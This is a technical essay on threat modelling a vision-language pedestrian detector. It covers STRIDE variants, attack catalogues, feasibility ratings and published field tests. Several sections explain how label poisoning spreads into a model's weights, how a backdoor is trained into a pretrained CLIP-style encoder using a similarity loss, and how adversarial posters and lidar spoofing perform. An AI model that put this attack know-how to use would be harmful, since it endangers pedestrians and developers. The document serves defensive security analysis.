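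The blog post also raises a more serious doubt about whether analysts without special training would generally uncover such attacks using STRIDE. A network engineer who reaches the cell for tampering with DF-1 may think of altered packets and move on without considering a poster, even though the category is broad enough to include it.

Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying too much about terminology. In their example, removing an entry from a list of sales computers stops a salesperson from registering sales. They call this tampering but acknowledge that it could be denial of service. They also welcome some redundancy, since finding the same threat twice does less harm than missing it. However, duplicates cause trouble once the team starts counting and rating threats. To limit them, the team can call a threat spoofing when the attacker lies about who or what sent the data, and tampering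 when the attacker changes the data, the model or the scene. The team then records the threat once and refers to it from any other cell where it came up.

If a threat is defined as something an attacker could do, the list should include an attacker spraying water on the lens but not bad weather. Wong Paz and colleagues include snow, rain and fog, and file "Spoofing Snow" under tampering, with heated sensors as the remedy, though they acknowledge that weather is not malicious. Bad weather belongs in the safety analysis, for which Zhang and colleagues cite ISO/PAS 21448, a standard on whether a vehicle function is safe as designed.

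### STRIDE-AI and the threat catalogues

In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani ask how each thing a machine-learning project produces could fail. They focus on seven data assets: requirements, raw data, labelled data, validation data, augmented data (extra training examples made by transforming existing ones), held-out test cases, and the model's outputs, which they call inferences. For each asset, the analyst looks up the ways it can fail, the security properties those failures violate, and the STRIDE categories that correspond to those properties.

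Listing the threats to each element brings up assets that a data flow diagram can easily hide, such as validation data. These are labelled examples that developers keep apart from the training images and use to check a model while it trains. Many developers stop training when the error on these examples rises, a technique called early stopping. Mauri and Damiani point out that even one altered validation example may cause a false rise and end training too soon. Zhang and colleagues use early stopping as a defence against poisoning, but they don't list validation images as assets, even though the defence depends on these images and they need protection too.

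Mauri and Damiani also redefine the six security properties for machine learning. Some definitions suit a detector well. For example, a model is available only if it produces useful outputs that differ clearly from random noise, so a detector that runs on time but reports nonsense would count as unavailable. Their definition of authorisation is harder to apply because it requires that only authorised parties can present inputs to the model, and anyone who walks past a car presents an input to its pedestrian detector.

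One demonstration of the method uses a system that predicts equipment failures for a renewable energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to a logging device, which signs them. The company later adds labels and sends the labelled data to another platform to train a model. The analysts look up which security properties labelled data needs, find integrity and authenticity, and so examine tampering and spoofing.

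The analysts then split tampering into injecting false readings and changing the labels on genuine ones. They delete the first branch because the logging device's signatures rule out injected readings. The signatures don't protect the labels, which the company adds after the device has signed the data.

The published general table lists spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege as threats to raw data. It omits tampering, even though the same row describes an attack in which someone secretly modifies raw data, and the table for the energy case does include tampering. An analyst who followed the general table mechanically would miss the threat of altered camera images. Mauri and Damiani present only the energy case, which involves power readings instead of images, and they do not test whether analysts find more threats with their method than with ordinary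 STRIDE.

The 2026 framework by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz has the same name but is a separate work, and its list of references does not include the earlier paper. It replaces each STRIDE category with a counterpart for generative AI:

| STRIDE category | Counterpart in the 2026 framework | Use for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as a trusted model service | Limited, unless the detector runs as an online service |
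| Tampering | Poisoned data or model | Applies directly |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where outputs came from | Applies directly |
| Information disclosure | Reconstructing training data from a model's answers | Applies if the training images are private |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | Applies directly |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting round a model's safety training | Does not apply, since the detector follows no instructions |

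The framework's tampering row concerns lasting changes to a model's behaviour. None of the six rows covers an image altered to fool a trained vision model, which is one of the main threats to a pedestrian detector. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that they designed the framework mainly for language models and that it does not yet cover adversarial attacks on models that combine several types of input. Two frameworks are called "STRIDE-AI", so a team searching for that name should check which one it has found.

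A team can compare its own list of threats with the specific attacks in a threat catalogue. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, published one in 2020. Mauri and Damiani describe it as a design-level analysis that identifies 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system and picks out a top ten. Because the system is generic, the team has to work out which of its own elements each risk affects.

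ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the US research organisation MITRE, collects attacks on AI systems. It groups attack techniques under tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 version. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) lists 84 techniques and 42 case studies as of February 2026. MITRE (2026) reported in May that the project had been expanding its coverage of language models and of AI agents, which act with little human oversight, so a larger catalogue does not necessarily contain more entries about cameras. A team should record which version it used, since a threat list checked against an old version may lack newer attacks.

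Since September 2025, ATLAS has recorded how strong the evidence for each technique is, which will help the team rate likelihood. The grade "feasible", for instance, means that researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is better suited to describing an attack precisely. NIST presents it as voluntary guidance with common terms for evasion (including adversarial examples), poisoning and privacy attacks. It classifies attackers by what they know, from white-box attackers with full knowledge of the model to black-box attackers who can only query it. A threat record that includes the attacker's level of knowledge is easier to compare with published experiments.

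The chart covers every element in the diagram but gives only a broad category of threat for each. After working through it, the team can turn to the catalogues, which describe real attacks but aren't tied to the particular diagram, and look for the element each entry would affect. If there is none, either the attack is irrelevant or the diagram is incomplete. For example, an entry about validation data would reveal that the VLPD diagram leaves that data out.

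### The threat record

STRIDE does not prescribe a format for writing threats down. Scandariato and colleagues used a template for misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a system. The template includes a section on "capture points", where the team could prevent or detect the misuse. These points help the team derive security requirements.

Wong Paz and colleagues use a simpler table that lists each threat's identifier, description, STRIDE category, attack method and recommended controls. It is quick to read, but it has no column for the diagram element or the assumptions behind the threat. If authentication were added to the camera link, a reader would have to reread all 42 entries to find the ones affected.

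The record below combines both formats and adds the missing fields. It describes VLPD without the controls that Zhang and colleagues propose. The ratings are blank because the team should agree on what the threat is before judging how serious it is.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | DF-1, tampering, no. 2 |
| Threat | Someone moves pedestrian boxes in the training labels |
| Element | DF-1, which brings labels into the training pipeline; in a fuller diagram, the flow from the annotators to the label store |
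| Category and property | Tampering; integrity |
| Asset | The boxes that people drew around pedestrians |
| Stage | Training |
| Attacker | An annotator, an employee or an intruder who can edit labels; needs no access to the car and no knowledge of the model's weights |
| Assumptions | The labels come from outside the team, and no second person checks them |
| Attack | The attacker moves the centres of some boxes from pedestrians to objects such as trees or streetlights |
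| Immediate result | The detector learns to report those objects as pedestrians and may learn to miss real people |
| Existing controls | None |
| Possible controls | Restrict who can edit labels; sign each version after review; compare new labels with a protected set of verified images |
| Detection | A second annotator labels a random sample, and the team investigates disagreements |
| Security requirement | P-3 trains only on label versions that a second person has reviewed and signed |
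| Related threats | Posing as the label supplier; denying a label change; tampering with the verified images |
| Evidence | Zhang and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on VLPD in an experiment |
| Owner | Data engineer |
| Review when | The label supplier changes, or live images start to enter the training set |
| Likelihood | Not yet rated |
| System impact | Not yet rated |
| Operational consequence | Not yet rated |

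## Tracing a threat across interactions

An analyst who lists threats one element at a time can miss a threat that depends on two parts of the system together. Suppose a pretrained encoder contains a backdoor that a certain sticker triggers. The encoder passes its accuracy tests because no test image shows the sticker, and the sticker doesn't affect other detectors. But if a pedestrian wears the sticker in front of a car that uses this encoder, the detector may not report the pedestrian. An analyst who examined the encoder and the camera images separately might not record a threat for either.

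*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) describes a study that applied STRIDE to a laboratory model of power grid equipment. According to Le, the method was quick and effective for single components, but it lists threats without combining them, so it could miss threats that arise only from interactions between components.

The STRIDE-per-interaction variant partly fills this gap. For each interaction in the diagram, the analyst considers the source, the data flow and the destination together. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) gives the example of a sensor that sends readings to a home gateway with no log, so the gateway can later deny having received them.

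A reference chart narrows the categories for each type of interaction. The table below covers all six categories for one interaction in VLPD, the delivery of a pretrained encoder from EE-2 to P-1.

| Category | Question about the delivery |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | How does the receiving server know that the file comes from the real supplier? |
| Tampering | Would the server notice if someone had replaced the file on the way? |
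| Repudiation | Could either side deny which version it sent or received? |
| Information disclosure | Does the download reveal which encoder the detector uses, so that an attacker can practise on a copy? |
| Denial of service | If the file does not arrive, does the pipeline fall back on an unchecked copy? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could the file run commands on the server when the server loads it? |

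Most of these questions concern what the destination does with what the source sends. The element-to-category chart lists the supplier, the flow and the process in separate rows, so analysts using it don't have to consider how the three interact.

### Experiments comparing the two variants

Shostack recommends the element version for beginners and calls the interaction version "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". Mbaka and Tuma tested both on 45 master's students, who worked in 21 pairs and one group of three. Twelve of these teams analysed a home monitoring system by element, and ten by interaction. Each team drew a data flow diagram and listed threats. The researchers marked the threats against their own list and counted any threat without a description as incorrect. Precision is the share of a team's listed threats that were correct.

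| Average per pair | By element | By interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Incorrect threats | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Hours spent | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Correct threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.43 |

One interaction pair raised the hourly average by listing 40 threats in about 55 minutes, 30 of them wrong. Without that pair, the average falls to about 2.8. However, that pair does not explain the whole difference, because six of the ten interaction pairs found more than four correct threats per hour, compared with three of the twelve element pairs.

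The differences in speed and precision were not statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the differences were small enough to ignore, with limits of 0.5 correct threats per hour and five percentage points of precision. These equivalence tests start from the assumption that the true difference is larger than the limit, and a small p-value is evidence against that assumption. The p-values were 0.72 for speed and 0.40 for precision, so neither test showed equivalence.

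The failed equivalence tests show only that the data could not rule out a difference larger than the limit, so they do not support Mbaka and Tuma's conclusion that the variants are not equivalent. The pairs' results varied so much that both tests would have failed even if the two groups' averages had been identical.

In the original experiment, with 110 students in larger teams, the element teams were instead faster, finding 4.35 correct threats per hour against 3.27 for the interaction teams. That difference was not significant either. But the element teams found a significantly larger share of the threats on the researchers' list, 62% against 49%, a measure the replication left out. Neither experiment counted threats between components separately, although finding them is the main reason to use the interaction version. A team could reasonably use the element chart for the whole diagram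 and save the interaction questions for flows that cross a trust boundary.

### Following a threat past one interaction

Even the interaction version looks at only one source and one destination at a time, so the analyst has to connect the interactions to see a longer attack. Christl and Tarrach (2021) illustrate this in *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* with a phone app that sends a user's login details unencrypted to a service whose data is encrypted. An attacker intercepts the login details on the wireless link, poses as the user and requests the data. The attacker then has a copy of the data but may still have to break its encryption.

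Christl and Tarrach's tool, ThreatGet, searches an extended data flow diagram for patterns that analysts write as rules. A team working on VLPD might write a rule that flags any route from an outside supplier to P-3 that has no validation step. The tool could repeat the search whenever the diagram changed. It would miss a chain that no rule describes, or one that starts with a supplier missing from the diagram.

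Without such a tool, the team can trace a threat by hand. At each step, the team asks what passes to the next element, whether the damage spreads, what could stop it and when the effect appears.

### A poisoned image that becomes altered weights

Zhang and colleagues follow altered images from EE-1 through DF-1 to P-1 and then P-2. The table continues the path to the deployed detector and combines controls they propose with a few additions.

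| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| EE-1 to P-1, through DF-1 | The pipeline accepts an altered training image and extracts its features | Screening for unusual images; comparison with verified images |
| P-1 to P-2 | The features produce misleading pseudo labels for that image | A person checks a sample of the score maps |
| P-2 to P-3 | Training adjusts the detector's weights to fit the image and its labels | Early stopping; tests on verified images before release |
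| P-3 to P-4 | The altered weights reach the cars | Release to a few cars first; return to an older version |

A supplier's signature would help at the first step only if the supplier signed the image before the attacker altered it. Zhang and colleagues also require comparing new data with a "golden dataset" of verified samples, equal in size to at least 10% of the training data. CityPersons has 2,975 training images, so its golden dataset would need about 300.

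Zhang and colleagues write that distortions in the early stages amplify as they pass through the system, but in P-1 and P-2 the damage is limited to the altered image. It grows mainly in P-3, where training turns information from one image into weights that the detector applies to every later image. Deleting the image after training does not repair the weights, so the developers have to retrain from a version that never learned from the image or go back to an older detector. Experiments are needed to determine how much a given amount of poisoning harms VLPD.

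Restricting access to the training server would not stop this attack, because P-3 is working as its engineers intended. An analyst who considered tampering with P-3 in isolation might still choose that defense, because they might picture an intruder on the server.

The effect is delayed until the next training run and reaches cars on the road only when the developers release the new version. An adversarial example in a live image can also travel along DF-1, but it affects the detector's output at once and leaves the weights unchanged. If the car sends that image back for training, the image could have both effects.

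### A pretrained encoder that carries a backdoor

An attacker can build a backdoor into an encoder by training it to confuse two inputs. *Assimilation Matters* gives the general aim as a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = 1 − S(f\*(b), f(t))

Here b is an input that contains the trigger, t is the attacker's chosen target, f is the original encoder, f\* is the backdoored one, and S measures how similar their outputs are. The loss is smallest when the backdoored encoder represents the triggered input the same way the original represents the target. Against a pedestrian detector, the attacker might choose an empty road as the target, so that a person wearing the trigger produces features like those of an empty road.

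A backdoored encoder from EE-2 would enter VLPD by two routes, because Liu and colleagues use the same pretrained visual encoder twice. The frozen copy could produce false pseudo labels, but only for training images that contain the trigger. The other copy supplies the detector's starting weights and could carry the backdoor into the car even if the trigger never appeared in those images.

Further training on clean images may not remove the backdoor. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, researchers trained a backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean photographs for three epochs, and the attack still succeeded 94.17% of the time on average. VLPD uses a different version of CLIP and trains it to find pedestrians, so the figure does not apply directly, but a team should not count on its own training to remove a backdoor.

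The threat can spread from one encoder to every detector built on it, including later versions that start again from the same file. It is easiest to stop before the team adopts the encoder, which is when Zhang and colleagues require security validation of outside models.

Methods for detecting backdoors often apply to only one part of a model. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) proposes a way to check the text encoders of models such as CLIP without knowing the original training data or how the model will later be used. VLPD uses the text encoder only to convert its fixed class names into lists of numbers. It could pass this check and still have a backdoor in its visual encoder, which processes every live image.

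*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the trigger in images instead. It divides an image into 256 patches, hides them one after another in random order, and runs the encoder on each partly hidden version. With a normal image, the encoder's output changes gradually. With a triggered image, the output barely changes at first, because the trigger dominates, and then jumps once enough of the trigger is hidden. The method groups similar outputs and flags the image if it finds more than one group.

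Huang and colleagues report that BackdoorIDS outperformed earlier defences on several kinds of encoder, including CLIP. However, it uses the first three quarters of the sequence, or about 192 encodings per image. A camera recording 30 frames a second would need almost 5,800 encodings a second, so the method looks more practical for recorded footage than for a moving car. They tested it on tasks such as classification and captioning. A small trigger on a distant pedestrian might affect only part of a street image and not produce the same jump.

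The pre-release tests that Zhang and colleagues require could also miss the backdoor. A model must keep at least 80% of its normal performance under specified adversarial attacks, but the image changes calculated for those attacks may not reproduce the attacker's trigger.

A backdoor in a newly supplied encoder has no effect on the current detector. It enters the system at the next training run that uses the encoder, then stays dormant until a trigger appears in front of a car, when it takes effect immediately. Months may pass between the delivery and the first missed pedestrian, so the team needs to keep its records of which encoder went into which release.

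### A blocked flow of images

Zhang and colleagues trace a blocked DF-1 through P-1 to P-2 and P-3, which stop generating pseudo labels and training the detector. They conclude that the interruption affects real-time driving, but P-2 and P-3 run only during development. In the car, the relevant path runs from the camera through feature extraction to P-4, the deployed detector, which their trace omits.

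For live images, the effect is immediate and covers everyone in view. The danger grows at the next interaction, between P-4 and the driving software. If P-4 responds to missing frames by sending an empty list of boxes, the driving software may treat the road as clear. P-4 could instead report that it has no current image, and the driving software could then slow the car. The VLPD diagram omits this interaction.

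The team could stop the attack earlier with a second camera connection. Zhang and colleagues propose redundant data paths, automatic switching to backups, and firewalls. But if both connections pass through the same network switch, an attacker who disables the switch blocks both. The "safe mode" models they recommend for emergencies would not help either, because those models also need images.

Blocking training images has a delayed effect. The cars continue to use their current detector, and the developers can resume training once the images return. A partial block may be more harmful because it is harder to notice. If an attacker blocks only the night-time images, training can finish normally and produce a detector that performs worse in the dark. The denial-of-service attack has then altered the detector's weights, although the attacker changed no images. The developers could detect the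 gap by counting images by place and time of day before each training run.

### Calculating the probability of a path

A team can estimate the probability that an attack passes through every step by multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. As an invented example, suppose the probability is 0.2 that someone alters an image before the next training run, 0.5 that the altered image passes validation, and 0.3 that it then changes the detector in the way the attacker wants. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03.

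P(whole path) = P(altered) × P(passes, given altered) × P(changes detector, given altered and passed)

= 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03

Each probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier steps. The 0.5 is the probability that an altered image passes validation. If the team instead used the share of ordinary images that pass, say 0.99, it would get about 0.06, twice the correct result. The 0.3 applies only to altered images that have passed validation, so the team cannot estimate it from an experiment with crude alterations that validation would have rejected.

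Le lists reporting probabilities without sensitivity analysis as a common failure of such models. Sensitivity analysis means varying the uncertain inputs to see how much the result changes. If the three invented figures could range from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.25 to 0.75, and 0.1 to 0.6, the result could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.18, a 72-fold range. Reporting only "3%" would hide that uncertainty.

The calculation can also overstate the benefit of a second check. Suppose the team adds a second check that lets through half of altered images. If the two checks fail independently, an altered image passes both with a probability of 0.25, and the whole path has a probability of 0.015. If instead one attacker in five controls an account that can approve the image at both checks, the probability of passing both is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the whole path has a probability of 0.024.

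*TRACE* (2026), a threat modelling method for organisations that rely on cloud services, criticises existing methods for not systematically including the question "what if the source of this request is already compromised?" In the VLPD case, an account that can edit both the training images and the golden dataset could alter the images and then change the golden dataset to match, so the screening software would compare two sets of false data and find nothing unusual.

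Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, two people must approve each model version. The rule reduces this risk only if the approvals come from separate accounts. If one person fills both roles, an attacker may need only one stolen login to approve the poisoned model.

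## Rating likelihood

For VLPD, Zhang and colleagues had the SecMLOps engineer rate the likelihood of each threat on the team's list as high, medium or low "based on known attack patterns". They don't define the three levels, so a reader can't tell whether "high" means the engineer expected an attack every month or every ten years. They also don't say which attack patterns the engineer used.

The period alone can change the rating. Suppose attempts occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, and each succeeds with probability s. The probability of at least one success in T years is then:

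P = 1 − e^(−λsT)

With one attempt every five years (λ = 0.2) and a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), the probability of at least one successful attack is about 10% over one year and 63% over ten. A team might therefore rate the same threat unlikely for a short trial and likely for a car that stays on the road for ten years.

The rating also depends on the attacker and on the version of the system. An annotator can alter labels far more easily than a stranger can, and an attack built for one detector may fail against the next release. A usable rating therefore specifies both, as in "medium likelihood that an outsider makes release 2.1 miss a pedestrian at least once during 2027, in a fleet of 200 cars".

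Known attack patterns are also an uneven guide to likelihood, because they reflect what researchers chose to study. The 2024 *SoK* (systematization of knowledge) by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers on vehicle cameras. Fourteen dealt with objects or light in front of the camera, and only one with an attack on the link between the camera and the computer. That ratio is weak evidence of which attack a criminal would choose.

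### Likelihood and attack feasibility

Attack feasibility is how easy an attack is to carry out, whether or not anyone is expected to try it. For example, dropping a stone on a car from a bridge is highly feasible even though few people do it, while a well-funded group might keep trying for months to break into a model supplier despite the difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues blur likelihood and vulnerability by defining their letters as the likelihood that a threat occurs, then calling them "a qualitative measure of vulnerability". They also support the high risk of poisoning by noting that altering 5–10% of the training data can significantly degrade the model. This is evidence of how much harm poisoning does, but not of how often anyone attempts it. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) similarly equates a low required effort with a higher likelihood of a successful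 attack, which is reasonable only if attackers want the results of easy attacks as much as those of hard ones.

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, uses attack feasibility instead of likelihood and combines it with the severity of harm to give a risk value from 1 to 5. The main argument for feasibility is that engineers can check it. They can find out whether making an adversarial poster takes a day or six months, but nobody has good figures on how many people want to make one. The drawback is that a team may spend its budget defending against an easy attack that no one has a reason to carry out.

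Motive is hard to judge for attacks on perception, since someone who wants to injure a pedestrian has simpler ways to do it. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reply that false laser signals differ from thrown rocks because they exploit the self-driving technology itself. An attacker might use them to damage a driverless taxi service's reputation. The team can account for both points by rating feasibility first, then adjusting for motive and exposure, and recording the two judgements separately.

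### The attack-potential method

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating feasibility in an annex, but does not prescribe one. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which adds up points for five kinds of difficulty. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the example values.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
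| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding a weakness, developing the attack, and applying it. The window of opportunity describes the attacker's access to the target. Breier and Hou rate it as unlimited for a car's owner, moderate for a repair workshop, and difficult for a stranger who would have to remove a part and put it back unnoticed. It is also unlimited for an analyst who buys a spare unit of the same type.

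Teams should note which version of the table they used. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* gives 10 points for up to six months instead of 17, and this seven-point difference is larger than the medium range.

The annex's other two methods are quicker. One looks only at how the attacker reaches the target: it rates an attack over a network as high, from an adjacent network as medium, through local access as low, and through physical access as very low. The other uses four measures from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to score software flaws:

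E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires, and U for whether a user must act. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. The method rates anything up to 1.05 as very low. Breier and Hou object that both methods give every physical attack the lowest rating, no matter how well the engineers protected the component.

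Neither method has an obvious category for an attack that uses a roadside poster. The attack is physical, but the attacker never touches the car. If the team chose "physical", both methods would rate its likelihood as very low, even though anyone can put a poster on a lamp post.

### Rating an altered scene in front of the camera

Suppose a stranger puts up a printed pattern at a crossing so that VLPD misses a person standing next to the pattern. The target is the published detector, without the controls Zhang and colleagues propose. The points below are judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones.

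| Factor | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month, to adapt a published method, print several versions and try them outdoors | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert, because the attacker has to rework code written for other detectors | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public, since anyone can download the detector's code | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: anyone can reach the roadside, but someone may take the poster down | 1 |
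| Equipment | Standard: a rented graphics processor, a printer and a camera | 0 |
| Total | High feasibility | 11 |

The result depends largely on two of these judgements, knowledge of the target and elapsed time. If the car contained a commercial version with confidential weights, knowledge of the target would add 7 points, raising the total to 18 (medium). If instead no published method worked and the attacker needed up to six months to develop one, elapsed time would rise to 17 points and the total to 24 (low). With both changes, the total would be 31 (very low). The poster can therefore receive any of the four ratings even if the detector resists it equally well each time.

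Breier and Hou found the same instability in attacks on vehicle hardware. One of their examples, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check, received all four ratings depending on the attacker's access and whether someone had already published the attack. They also cite earlier industry critics who reported that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving, concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort.

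Developing an attack and repeating it take different amounts of work. The scheme for certifying smart cards rates the two separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. If the first attacker shared a finished poster file, a second person could print it within a day without expertise, and the total would drop from 11 to 1. A team can record both totals, since the first describes the threat today and the second the threat after publication.

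### Rating an altered pretrained model

The supply-chain threat is that VLPD's developers train on an encoder that contains a backdoor. An attacker could upload an altered copy of the encoder to a public site under a similar name, or break into the genuine supplier and replace the real file. In both cases, the attacker would later have to show the trigger to a car.

| Factor | Altered copy under a similar name | Break-in at the supplier |
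|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month to train and test the backdoor: 4 | Up to six months, including the break-in: 17 |
| Expertise | An expert in machine learning: 6 | Multiple experts, since the break-in needs other skills: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public, because Liu and colleagues name the encoder they use: 0 | Restricted details of how the supplier releases files: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate, because the team has to pick the wrong file at its next download: 4 | Difficult, because the attacker has to replace the file before the download and stay unnoticed: 10 |
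| Equipment | Standard, such as rented processors: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14, medium | 38, very low |

When an attacker can carry out a threat in several ways, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility, so this threat is rated medium, one point away from high. If a developer routinely searches public sites for the newest encoder, the attacker's window of opportunity would be rated easy, which would cut the total to 11 and make the threat's feasibility high.

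The similar-name attack is no harder than the break-in on any of the five factors. Breier and Hou use such comparisons to decide when an easier attack makes a sophisticated one irrelevant. The break-in becomes relevant again once the team blocks the similar-name attack, for example by accepting only a file whose digital fingerprint matches the one the supplier published. That check would not catch a break-in if the intruder could also change the published fingerprint.

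The quick method based on the attack vector would reverse the order of the two threats. The team would rate both ways of delivering the encoder as high, because they work over a network, and the poster as very low if they classed it as physical. The choice of method can therefore determine which threat the team deals with first.

### What field tests do to the ratings

The rating for the poster assumes that a method from a research paper works outdoors against a real product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, gives reason to doubt this. The researchers used published methods to try to hide traffic signs from four production cars driving at 5 mph. The attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time across 30 combinations, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

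One likely reason is spatial memorisation, a feature of many commercial systems that keeps a sign in memory once the car has recognised it. Hiding a sign from such a car requires fooling the camera during the whole approach, while creating a false sign may require fooling it only briefly. A car that tracks pedestrians from frame to frame might have some of the same protection against a poster that hides people.

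If only one combination in 15 works, an attacker may have to test many posters on the right model of car. That adds elapsed time and may require buying or renting one. The attack-potential table has no row for the chance of success, so the team has to express a low success rate as extra time, equipment or access.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) moves the likelihood rating for false signs back up. The researchers used an image generator to make DiffSign posters, 60 cm square, which models read as traffic signs although most people did not. Each poster took 27 minutes to generate on one graphics processor. In road tests, they drove cars with two commercial recognition systems past the posters ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

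They ran these drives on a sunny afternoon with two types of sign, and judged success by what appeared on the car's screen, not whether the car braked. In separate outdoor recordings with a research model, the false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night. Only 41% of the people surveyed thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so a passer-by might report one. A team could reasonably consider that when rating the window of opportunity.

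DiffSign also did much better than an older method, SIB, on detectors the attacker had not used to prepare the attack. In simulation, SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time against the model it was designed for, but less than 5% against most others. A rating based on SIB's best figure would greatly overstate the threat to most other detectors.

These tests concern signs, not pedestrians, and none used VLPD. They should make a team cautious about copying a success rate from a paper, but they don't show that VLPD resists posters. Breier and Hou propose a strict rule for hardware, under which an implementation gets no credit for resistance until someone has produced the required evidence. If a team applied this rule to VLPD, the poster would keep its high feasibility rating until outdoor tests justified a lower one.

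#### Lidar at speed and distance

Sato and colleagues considerably changed the evidence for rating how likely attacks are on a car that combines cameras with lidar. Earlier physical tests of false laser signals had covered vehicle speeds only up to 5 km/h and distances up to 15 metres. Sato and colleagues built a device that finds the lidar with an infrared camera, follows it with a motor, and fires laser pulses at it from up to 110 metres away. On a private road, they drove a car towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane and tried to erase the pedestrian from the lidar's data.

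At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time while the car was between 70 and 20 metres away. Twenty metres is the braking distance at that speed, not counting the driver's or computer's reaction time. The researchers then tested a newer lidar that uses pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether returning pulses match the ones the sensor sent. A modified attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres.

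Even that half may overstate the attack's effect. With no attack, the detector used with the newer lidar found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at 20–30 metres. Unless the researchers excluded such misses from the success rate, the attack may have caused almost no additional misses at that distance.

In another test, self-driving software controlled the vehicle. It normally stopped seven metres from an inflatable car, but under attack it failed to detect the car and hit it. For safety, the researchers ran this test at 5 km/h, so no single test combined high speed with automatic control. They describe their equipment as costly. If a team rated the equipment as bespoke and the expertise as multiple experts, those two factors alone would give 15 points and rule out a high rating. But the researchers published details of the hardware on their project websites, which makes the device easier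 to copy.

#### Newer attacks and their test conditions

Several later papers report high success rates, but a team should check the test conditions before using those rates in a rating. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a display that the attacker can switch on remotely and that emits near-infrared light, which people cannot see. They tested it on two traffic signs and 12 models, at distances of up to 20 metres and in varying light. The attacker needs more specialised equipment than a printer, but passers-by are less likely to notice the attack. It would affect VLPD only if the car's camera records near-infrared light.

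*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66–73% for a camouflage pattern that hides vehicles, but the researchers photographed it on a 1:18 scale model. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), false vehicles and pedestrians fooled the perception software in 342 of 400 attempts. The researchers put the false objects directly into the sensor data, so a feasibility rating would also have to include the effort of getting that access or producing the same data with light. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) comes closer to field conditions because it used a real laser, which disrupted a moving sensor's estimate of its own position almost every time. However, the sensor was on a small robot-like rig, and the attack affected positioning, not pedestrian detection.

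Some new work also relies on older field tests. *ATLAS* (2026), a lidar benchmark unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name, simulates the removal attack that Sato and colleagues developed. It can help engineers compare detectors, but it does not independently show that the attack works on a road. In another *SoK* (2026), Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and also found limited real-world testing and a bias towards short-term evaluation.

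Fooling the detector may not change what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% of detections to fail but had no effect once researchers added tracking, planning and control. Likelihood also depends on the attacker's goal. In the simulations in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), attacks that made a car stop for no reason often worked on several driving systems, while attacks with other aims needed more tailoring. A team analysing a camera-based car should therefore rate "invents an obstacle" and "hides a pedestrian" as separate threats.

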